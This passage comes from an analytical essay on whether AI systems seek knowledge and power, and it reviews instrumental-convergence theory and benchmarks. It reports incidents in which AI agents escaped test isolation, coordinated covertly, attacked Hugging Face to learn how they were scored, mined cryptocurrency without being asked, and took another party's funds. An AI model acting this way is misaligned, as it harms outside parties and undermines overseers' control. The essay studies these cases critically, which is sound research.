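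A defender of Musk could answer that people keep inventing things, so the city's yield needn't fall so quickly. But if the system came to treat much of what people do as noise, like the coin flips, it would no longer value their unpredictability.

A system could also find people interesting and still treat them badly. Scientists are very interested in mice and run harmful experiments on them, and an epidemic can teach scientists more than a healthy population does. A system that wanted to understand people might learn faster from controlled experiments than from letting them live as they chose. The same problem applies to a system that aims to seek truth, since it can have accurate beliefs about suffering without wanting to prevent it.

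Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that nobody knows how to give an AI system exactly the goal they intend. In July 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot that Musk promotes as truth-seeking, praised Hitler in public posts that the company later deleted. The incident is evidence that announcing an aim isn't enough to instil it, though it doesn't test what a truly curious system would do. If a developer did learn to instil goals precisely, it would do better to include concern for people directly than to hope that curiosity would produce it.

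### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Michael Cohen and other colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own and doesn't act to bring anything about.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories:

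P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose the data make it 70 percent likely that heat causes paint to separate and 30 percent likely that a bad resin does. If a warm batch has a 90 percent chance of separating under the first theory and a 20 percent chance under the second, its overall chance of separating is 69 percent. The system reports that figure and has no goal concerning what the factory does next.

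An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person might, so it can learn to flatter or mislead. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues hope people could use it to speed up research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate was too high.

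Science also requires choosing experiments, and it's less clear that a system can do this well without becoming an agent. It doesn't need to be an agent in the simplest case, where a researcher lists a hundred experiments and the system estimates how much information each would yield, using a formula like the one for Orseau's agent. The researcher then chooses one, and might reject the most informative because it is dangerous.

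A real research programme involves a sequence of experiments, and each result affects what to try next. A system that chose the whole sequence to gain as much information as possible would in effect be a knowledge-seeking agent. Calling it a question-answering system would make little difference if a laboratory automatically carried out its suggestions. Anyone could build other agents from a question-answering system in the same way, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and then taking that action.

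Competition also creates pressure to build systems that act. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that these will outperform systems that only advise, partly because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Even a system that only answers questions has to decide which theories to examine first, since no computer can examine them all. That choice needn't involve goals about the outside world, but a developer would have to make sure that training didn't introduce them.

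Forecasts create a further difficulty because people may respond to them in ways that make them true. A system rewarded in training for predictions that come true might learn to prefer answers that influence events. One precaution is to train the system to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Progress so far consists mainly of an organisation and some theory. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build the Scientist AI, with about $30 million. In 2024, he and colleagues had released *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which derives limits on the probability that an action causes harm when the true theory is unknown, and tests them on a toy problem. The limits rely on finding theories that are both plausible and pessimistic, so a guardrail based on them may block many safe actions. The design does address the danger in Minsky's story,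 because a system without goals has no use for the Earth's resources. It is much more doubtful that such a system could make discoveries as quickly as an agent.

### A bounded task

OpenAI took a more ordinary approach to the mathematics it released in October 2026, which included the 9/4 bound on the matrix multiplication exponent. It gave a model a long list of problems and asked for solutions. OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September it credited the model with resolving more than 100 long-standing open problems.

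According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, which OpenAI had expanded because its models were nearing perfect scores on its existing maths tests. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so there are more manuscripts than problems. If each family covers one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of the problems in the evaluation.

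The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The blog thezvi (2026) describes this as the average per solution found, which doesn't show how much computing the failed attempts used. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Even that total is far less than the company used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on that problem at the same time for 88 hours.

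OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, though some results took several attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model. The article adds that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, though thezvi quotes one line, which instructs the model to find a complete solution even if the problem is unsolved.

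### The withdrawals and the checking

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

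Machine checking covers less than half of the release. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, initially came with code in Lean, the proof-checking language. By late November, Infobae put the share at about 42 percent of the main results. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

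Human checking is slow because much of the writing is poor. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, and that only one had a formal check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. However, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told reporters that the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

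A formal proof can also differ from its accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

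A later claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, had a related problem. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, but a committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post hosted at Columbia University, describes the committee's assessments as mostly checking that the formal statements match the claims in words. The post rejects supporters' claim that the work solves half of the prize problem. Lean can remove nearly all doubt about the steps of a proof, but people can still disagree about whether it proves what they wanted to know.

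### What the release reveals about goals

Minsky imagined a machine that needed the whole Earth to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis. One of the most striking results in the October release concerns the same hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew of a region beside the line that contains no zeros, but it narrows further up. The new paper claims a strip without zeros whose width doesn't shrink to nothing. The work departed from OpenAI's standard procedure, and a person edited the paper for readability. But the model didn't need a lasting desire to know the answer, or any resources beyond the computers OpenAI supplied.

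The release is therefore good evidence that a system can make important discoveries through limited tasks. The model received a problem, worked on it and returned a manuscript. The developer chose when to stop and what to do with the answer. Repeating this 4,000 times produces a lot of mathematics without giving the model a reason to continue any single attempt forever.

The papers are weak evidence of what the model wanted, because a system that loved mathematics, one that wanted to follow instructions and one with no stable goals might all have produced them. OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. Even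 if the mathematicians are right, choosing a question doesn't require curiosity. The Absolute Zero models also posed their own problems, because training rewarded it.

We also can't conclude that the model would have left more resources alone. It may have had no way to obtain them, or training may have discouraged it from trying. The problems it failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands, would be more informative than its successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them so that mathematicians can judge what the model can't do. These failures could also help people judge the model's goals, because a system that is stuck has the most to gain from more computing power or from cheating, as OpenAI's agents did in a cybersecurity evaluation that July.

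## What present AI systems do to gain knowledge

OpenAI's agents cheated in that July evaluation partly by trying to find out something nobody had asked them to learn. This is one of the few known cases of present AI systems making a great effort to gain knowledge. But systems gather information for different reasons, and the results can look alike to an observer.

### Telling three behaviours apart

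Suppose an AI agent is using a factory's computer to schedule 40 batches of paint. If it opens the table of cleaning times because it needs them to make the schedule, it is gathering task information. If it lists every folder at the start of every job, whether or not the job calls for it, it has a habit of exploring. If it reads the manuals for machines it isn't using and saves notes for later jobs, it is seeking general knowledge, which here includes new tools and skills as well as facts.

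An agent might open the same file for any of these reasons, so a record of what it opened is weak evidence of why. We could learn more by changing the job. The factory could put the cleaning times in the agent's instructions, so that the agent has nothing left to look up, or convince the agent that no notes will survive and that it will get no more jobs.

| Reason for searching | The instructions already contain the facts | Nothing carries over to later jobs |
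|---|---|---|
| The task needs the information | Searching stops | Searching continues |
| Habit | Searching continues | Searching continues |
| General knowledge for later use | Searching continues | Searching stops |

Real agents won't always fit the table, since a careful agent may check facts it already has, and an agent may have several reasons at once. What the agent gives up also matters. Reading a manual while a program runs takes almost nothing from the job, but missing the deadline to read one would be much stronger evidence that the agent valued the knowledge for something other than the job.

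Planning can lead an AI system to gather information. A language model making a schedule can write out what it knows, notice that it lacks the cleaning times, and look for them because they would change the schedule. Training can produce the same behaviour without any plan. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Four begin by listing the files, and three of those succeed. Of the four that start writing code at once, only one succeeds. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely overall to start by listing the files, although the reward isn't based on doing so. After thousands of such problems, the model may list the files even when it doesn't need to.

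Training of this kind is less likely to produce a search for general knowledge. The reward usually depends on one problem, so writing notes for other problems earns nothing and may use up the time available. Developers could change this by letting the system keep its notes across a series of problems and rewarding its total score. Otherwise, a system would probably seek general knowledge only if its goals included later results and it planned for them.

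### A network that learned to explore

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to explore. In one task, the network chose among 11 levers. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1.1, and the position of the good lever changed from game to game. The eleventh lever never gave more than 1, but the size of its reward showed which lever was the good one. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant the second lever.

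The network was trained on games of five lever pulls and rewarded only for the payments it earned. The eleventh lever reveals which of the others is the good one. A player who pulls it first and then pulls the good lever four times earns 20.55 on average. A player who ignores it and tries the others in turn, staying with the good one if it turns up, earns about 11.35. When Wang and colleagues fixed the trained network's weights and gave it new games, it pulled the eleventh lever first and used what it learned.

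The network gave up a little money for information worth far more, as it should according to the theory of the value of information. But it may not have calculated that value, because a learned rule, "start with the eleventh lever and go where it points", would produce the same moves. Researchers could test this by marking the good lever from the start. A system that understood the mark and planned ahead would go straight to the good lever, while one following the rule would still pull the eleventh lever first, giving up money for information it no longer needed.

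### Tests of language models

*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, December 2024) tested whether language-model agents could use facts about themselves and their surroundings to complete tasks. Two of the tasks concerned knowledge. In directed exploration, the agent had to answer questions about a Linux computer by searching it. In undirected exploration, the agent was told that questions would follow and could look around freely first. The hardest versions gave no hints about which parts of the computer mattered.

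Both tasks measure whether an agent can gather knowledge, but they don't show that it would do so unasked, because the agents were assigned to explore. The agents were also instructed to reason about what they currently knew before every action. Fronsdal and Lindner chose this wording to get the agents' best performance, which suits a test of ability but makes the results a poor guide to what agents do by default.

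Another task in the set is a closer example of seeking knowledge as a means to an end. The agent had to solve arithmetic problems or puzzles, but it responded too slowly to finish in time. A settings file somewhere on the computer would let it speed itself up. An agent that looked for the file without being told about it would be seeking knowledge to become more capable, though only for that task.

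No model passed the hardest versions of the tests, even when Fronsdal and Lindner counted only the best of ten attempts. The leading commercial models at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best overall, and the open model Gemma 2 came close to them on several tasks. Fronsdal and Lindner attribute the failures mainly to the agents' weak reasoning about their own situation. However, the leading models succeeded only about half the time even when the prompt told them exactly how to modify themselves, so some failures probably came from difficulty making the change.

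These results are now mainly of historical interest. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were exploring their surroundings for days without any hint that they should.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving people. Another language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour. None of the groups concerns the search for knowledge, so the benchmark is only indirectly relevant to this subject.

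Some of the prompts almost ask for the behaviour they are meant to detect. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt and asks for its plans, including any steps people might not notice right away. A model that describes a secret plan may simply be answering the question. Another warns the model that its boss may replace it if he thinks the project will fail, then asks for a progress report.

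Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 tasks to successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model had first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and finally to solve problems that a program could check. The table gives a selection of the results:

| Stage of training | Responses showing the behaviour, out of 76 | Percent |
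|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0 |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 | 38.2 |
| Step 175 | 26 | 34.2 |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1 |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2 |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4 |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall. The evidence for the fall is stronger, because most of the rise came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is a single high result with lower ones on either side. At that step, two judge models agreed on only 55 percent of the responses, compared with 88 percent for the final version.

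Between the imitation stage and the final version, the behaviour disappeared from 13 tasks and appeared in three. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. A version of the model with 32 billion weights also improved, with the behaviour falling from 27 responses to 17.

Leading prompts alone can't explain the fall, because every version received the same ones, but they may still have inflated all the figures. A simple classifier given only a task's scores could predict whether the task's prompt used harmful framing with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for always guessing the more common kind of prompt.

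The length limit could also explain the fall. Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text. If training made the model reason at greater length, some later responses may have ended before they reached a plan. The model may also have become less likely to write such plans down but no less likely to act on them. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that practice at checkable problems steadily makes a model talk more like a power-seeker, but it can't establish what this model would do with real tools.

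### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in OpenAI's July evaluation had real tools. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must show that it can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or getting shared equipment and passwords.

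Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated judge would read the record of their work and reject such answers. Learning how the judge worked could therefore change what they submitted. In fact, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

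This is strong evidence that present systems will break rules to get knowledge that seems useful for a task, or at least for its score, but weaker evidence that each agent worked out the plan for itself. OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. If that helped some of them earn rewards, training may have strengthened a habit of looking for other agents and scoring details. Many agents also joined after reading messages from others that had already decided what to do.

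Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. They relied largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not match what caused their actions, and used other AI systems to sort through more than a thousand very long records. They also couldn't run the main model again, so they couldn't test whether new agents would still try to find out how the scoring worked after being told exactly how it did.

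### Unrequested cryptocurrency mining

ROME, an AI agent model from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, appears to have sought a resource. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. It then matched the alert times to episodes in which an agent was running code, and found that the agent had started the actions itself. These actions included using the team's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency, which earns digital money by doing calculations.

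The team writes that the agent wasn't prompted to mine and that its tasks didn't require it. The team calls such actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. But mining was instrumental only if the money would have served some goal, and the paper doesn't identify one. It doesn't quote the agent's reasoning or report that the agent tried to spend anything. Mining would also have been a strange way for the agent to become more capable, because it took computing power away from training.

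It is unclear which model did the mining. The paper describes the incident in its discussion of collecting training data, where the team ran several agent programs with different language models, but the same passage attributes the mining to reinforcement learning. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests a purposeful escape, which the paper doesn't establish.

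One simpler explanation is that the agent reproduced a familiar sequence of commands while trying things at random. The team had collected code from about a million public repositories, and some of it may well have dealt with mining. Another is that software supplied with a task contained hidden instructions. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues more generally that chance combinations of training, user inputs and infrastructure can produce what looks like an instrumental goal, even when the system's assigned purpose doesn't call for it. Without the agent's full records, nobody outside the team can choose between these explanations.

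In a much clearer case of money serving a task, an OpenAI agent took someone else's cryptocurrency during a test to pay a transaction fee it needed to cover to finish its task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. An agent can therefore take resources as a means without wanting to be rich. The case isn't evidence that the agent would have kept taking money after paying the fee.

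### Whether any system has sought knowledge for later use

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident may be the best examples of AI systems searching for general knowledge. They built tools that other agents could use and looked for methods that would work on many tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help other agents.

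But the knowledge was for passing the same evaluation, and the agents who gave up their chances couldn't expect to use it themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that some strongly pressured others to volunteer. Many volunteers had little of their budget left or believed they would fail anyway, so they gave up less than it seems. Agents that shared one aim could have good reason to divide the work this way, but agents that had simply learned to be cooperative might do the same. In either case, they need not have wanted knowledge for use after the evaluation.

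There is strong evidence that present agents seek information for ordinary tasks. They do so when asked, and the July incident shows that they sometimes do so against their developer's wishes. Wang's experiment shows that training can instil exploration, and large language models probably acquire similar habits, although none of the tests or incidents described here distinguishes habit from planning. There is very little evidence that present systems seek general knowledge for their own later use. A convincing case would be an agent that repeatedly sacrificed its current task to learn something useful only for later ones, and stopped when it was told that nothing would carry over.

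No AI system is known to have made a scientific discovery in order to become more capable. The agents in July learned about one company's test and the computers around it, which resembles spying more than scientific research. AI systems have made discoveries that improve AI, but their developers had asked them to do that research.

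## What this means for instrumental convergence arguments

The lack of clear examples so far doesn't settle how more capable systems will behave. Omohundro and Bostrom were making a prediction about such systems, and they reached it by reasoning about goals and means. Applied to knowledge, the argument from usefulness to danger goes like this:

1. Knowledge helps an agent achieve most of the final goals it might have.
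2. A capable agent will therefore seek knowledge.
3. Seeking knowledge takes resources, or gives the agent capabilities, that conflict with human interests.
4. Developers will find this tendency hard to remove.
5. So building capable agents is dangerous, even if nobody gives them a harmful goal.

Tarsney outlines a similar argument for power in general. He defends only a version of its first step and isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Someone could accept that knowledge is useful for almost everything and still doubt that an agent would go to much trouble to get it, or that anyone would suffer if it did.

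### Random goals and a choice of lotteries

To say that knowledge helps most goals, we need some way of counting goals. Tarsney imagines drawing an agent's utility function at random, under three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function. Second, every range of possible utility functions has some chance of being drawn. Third, the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goals.

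The agent then moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its strategy determines the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. In the simplest version, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

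Tarsney's first proposition is that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power in this sense. Suppose one door leads to a choice between a car and a boat, and another leads to a choice among a car, a boat and a piano. An agent that likes the piano best takes the second door. Any other agent can get its favourite through either door. If those agents choose a door at random, and each prize is equally likely to be the favourite, a random agent takes the second door two times in three.

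Tarsney's second proposition covers cases where the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. From any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could then move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others can benefit from this, so a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. Extra money or computing power might expand an agent's options in this way if it improved the agent's chances at whatever it tried, though Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

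Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, and often enlarges it. Suppose one of two buttons delivers a car and the other a boat, and a coin under a cup shows which is which. Without looking, an agent has an even chance of each prize, whichever button it presses. If it looks, it can get either prize for certain, or keep the even chance by ignoring the coin. It therefore has reason to look whether it wants the car or the boat. Tarsney's version extends Good's theorem from agents with a known goal to agents whose goals nobody knows.

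This solidly supports premise 1, but only where the information affects what the agent can bring about. Tarsney also counts improvements in reasoning as a way to get information, because they let an agent extract more from its existing evidence. These improvements fit his model less well, because his agent always finds the best strategy in its tree, however large, so better reasoning would add nothing. A limited reasoner can gain a lot from a proof or a better algorithm, but these propositions don't establish that.

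### Positions that power can't rank

In practice, one set of options rarely contains all of another. If looking at the coin takes an hour, an agent that looks loses the option of getting the car an hour sooner. Each position then offers an option that the other lacks, so neither proposition applies.

A better measure of power wouldn't solve this. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives that outcome a 25 percent chance.

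| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result if nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 100 percent | 92 percent |
| Chance of a good result if one outcome is good and nine are bad | 11 percent | 25 percent |

Agents that are easy to please want the power to prevent disasters, and agents that are hard to please want the power to bring about rare successes. A random draw of agents can lean heavily towards either kind without violating Tarsney's three conditions. Similarly, an easily pleased agent might research what could go wrong with its factory, while one that is hard to please might look for a breakthrough. Nearly every agent may want to know something, but we can't tell what without knowing more about its goal.

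An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and a failed attempt at absolute power brings 0. An agent that expects 0.1 without trying should try when its chance of success is above 10 percent, while one that expects 0.95 should try only when its chance is above 95 percent.

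Among discoveries, the argument is therefore most informative about those that could give an agent control over everyone else. Few discoveries come close to that, and most of those that do would also need factories, time and secrecy. Tarsney thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative about what an agent will do when many people and systems limit one another's power, as they do now.

### Useful to have, but not always worth seeking

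The "therefore" in premise 2 skips a step, because something can help an agent reach its goals without being worth the time it takes to get. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. An agent asked to fetch milk as soon as possible would fail at its task if it stopped to improve its mind.

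Gallow rejects the common reply that the drawbacks wouldn't deter a superintelligence because it would find everything easier. He argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right that we can't infer what an agent minds from how intelligent it is. Still, if a faster system needs a minute for research that takes a person a year, it gives up less of any goal that depends on time.

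Gallow tests premise 2 with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each complete history of the world gets a desirability score that is independent of the others. Given any two complete courses of action, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. But some biases appear when Sia has more than two options or faces a series of choices.

Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one history for certain, its expected utility is that history's score. If it might lead to any of four histories, its expected utility is an average of four scores, and high and low scores tend to cancel out, so the most attractive option is more often a predictable one. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable 38 percent of the time and the least predictable 29 percent.

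In many decisions, Sia also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between two outcomes, or change them and be certain to choose the first outcome. That makes three possible histories, and Sia keeps its desires in two of them. If the scores of all three histories come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best history is one where Sia keeps its desires.

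For a similar reason, Sia leans towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose it is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia usually does better to wait.

Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or technological innovation. Sia's preference for predictable acts may even bias it against both, since it can't easily predict what it would choose after becoming cleverer or what a new technology would do. Its preference for more choices can also favour risky acts. If surviving a round of Russian roulette led to another decision, and refusing to play left it with no more decisions, Sia would be more likely to play than to refuse.

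Gallow adds that a bias toward an act doesn't make the act likely. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either. Tarsney would reply that, for anyone worried about catastrophe, even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence seeks power is far too high. But the biases Gallow describes don't establish a probability that high.

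### A model with a tool in it

One objection is that none of Gallow's examples includes an act like enhancement or invention, which would put Sia in a better position to act later. Suppose an agent has five moves to set a dial that starts at zero. Each move can shift the dial one place up or down, or leave it alone. The agent can instead spend the first move making a tool that lets each of the other four moves shift the dial by up to ten places.

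If the agent's target for the dial is a whole number chosen at random from −40 to 40, there are 81 possible targets. The agent can reach only 11 of them without the tool, so it needs the tool for the other 70, or 86 percent. This is consistent with Gallow's theorem, which compares complete plans two at a time. Any two final positions are equally likely to be the target, but most of the best plans begin by making the tool, and we can't learn what most of the best plans have in common from pairwise comparisons.

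Gallow's own assumptions lead to the same result. Even if Sia had a separate random desire about every possible sequence of moves, 194,481 sequences start with the tool and only 243 don't, so its favourite would almost certainly start with the tool. This is an example of the bias Gallow describes towards acts that leave more choices for later. The bias he describes towards predictable acts would make Sia less likely to start with the tool if it didn't know what the tool would do. Whether a random agent would seek new technology therefore depends on how much freedom the technology adds and how uncertain its effects are.

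In the example of the coin and two buttons, the agent's bias towards information depends heavily on what it can care about. An agent that cares only about getting the car rather than the boat will always take a free look. In Gallow's model, Sia might also care about whether it looked, how the coin landed and which button it pressed. If it has an independent desire about each combination, drawn from the same bell curve, it looks only about 58 percent of the time, which is still a bias towards information but a much weaker one. Real goals are probably closer to the first case, since an agent that wants a car is unlikely to care as much about which button it presses.

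Gallow describes an agent that would give up resources to stay ignorant. His case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor gives the agent 100 paperclips if she expects the agent to hand one back. An agent that follows evidential decision theory and can't bind itself to a plan will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, and finish with 9. If it could bind itself, it would finish with 99. Such cases show that premise 2 has exceptions, but they require an unusually good predictor.

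### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin raises a different difficulty. The argument relies on the idea that gaining resources "promotes" an agent's goals, and it's hard to say what "promotes" means. One natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be under some baseline. But if the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who would be certain to get the job by staying quiet.

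Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. The instrumental convergence argument about knowledge then splits into two claims. Seeking a vast amount of knowledge rather than none would help most goals, but this is alarming only if the agent has no option in between. Seeking a vast amount rather than a moderate amount would be more alarming, but it doesn't help many goals. Sharadin's example is buying a stick of gum, for which a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar.

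A defender of instrumental convergence can point to open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He also argues that even if having extreme resources would be better than having moderate ones, pursuing them may not be better, because the attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways.

Both points are fair objections to Bostrom, who wanted a conclusion that held whatever the agent's goals were. They are weaker against someone worried about the systems companies will build. A company is more likely to ask for higher profits than for one stick of gum, and profits have no natural limit. The argument also doesn't need the word "promote". An agent that maximises expected utility compares all its options and takes the best, so we can ask whether a large research project would be the best one. Sharadin's insistence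 on considering alternatives is useful here, because a moderate option that takes few resources will often be better.

Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal describes. On this view, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but learning to count faster doesn't, at least until the agent uses the skill. This would remove most instrumental reasons to seek knowledge. It would also remove a traveller's reason to buy a ticket, since buying it doesn't move them closer to their destination. He notes that defenders of the view usually combine it with a view based on probability, which brings back the question of alternatives.

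### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known mathematical support for convergence is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose one door leads to a single state where the agent can stay forever, and another leads to a choice of three such states. An agent that cares enough about the distant future goes wherever the permanent reward is highest. The highest reward is behind the second door in three-quarters of the possible ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for environments with certain symmetries.

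According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that these theorems don't show what they are supposed to show and don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney himself thinks the theorems are limited because they assume that the agent maximises a sum of rewards collected over time, and because they assume a lot about its surroundings. One earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the world into separate regions with fixed rules for how resources grow.

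Some results partly answer these objections. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally, provided that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. Tarsney's own propositions don't rely on the assumption about rewards. But none of these results shows that training produces anything like a random goal, and Tarsney says explicitly that he hasn't argued for that.

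The 2021 theorem is also poor evidence that agents would seek knowledge in particular. It describes agents that already follow the best policy for their environment, so they have nothing left to find out. It can explain why an agent would avoid being switched off, but not why it would run an experiment.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the frame problem prevents an agent with one rigid goal from ever pursuing the convergent means successfully. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for example, would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and endless other things, along with all their interactions. This conclusion seems too strong. A chess program wins without examining every possible game, and a company can seek money without listing everything that might go wrong. An agent can likewise do a lot of good or harm with an imperfect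 plan, even though the frame problem rules out a perfect one.

### When a successor might not share the goal

Two of Bostrom's convergent means, becoming more capable and keeping one's present goals, can conflict, because a change that makes an agent more capable might also alter its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that this could stop AI systems from improving themselves. People worry that a more capable AI system won't share their goals, and a system that considers building a more capable successor has the same reason to worry.

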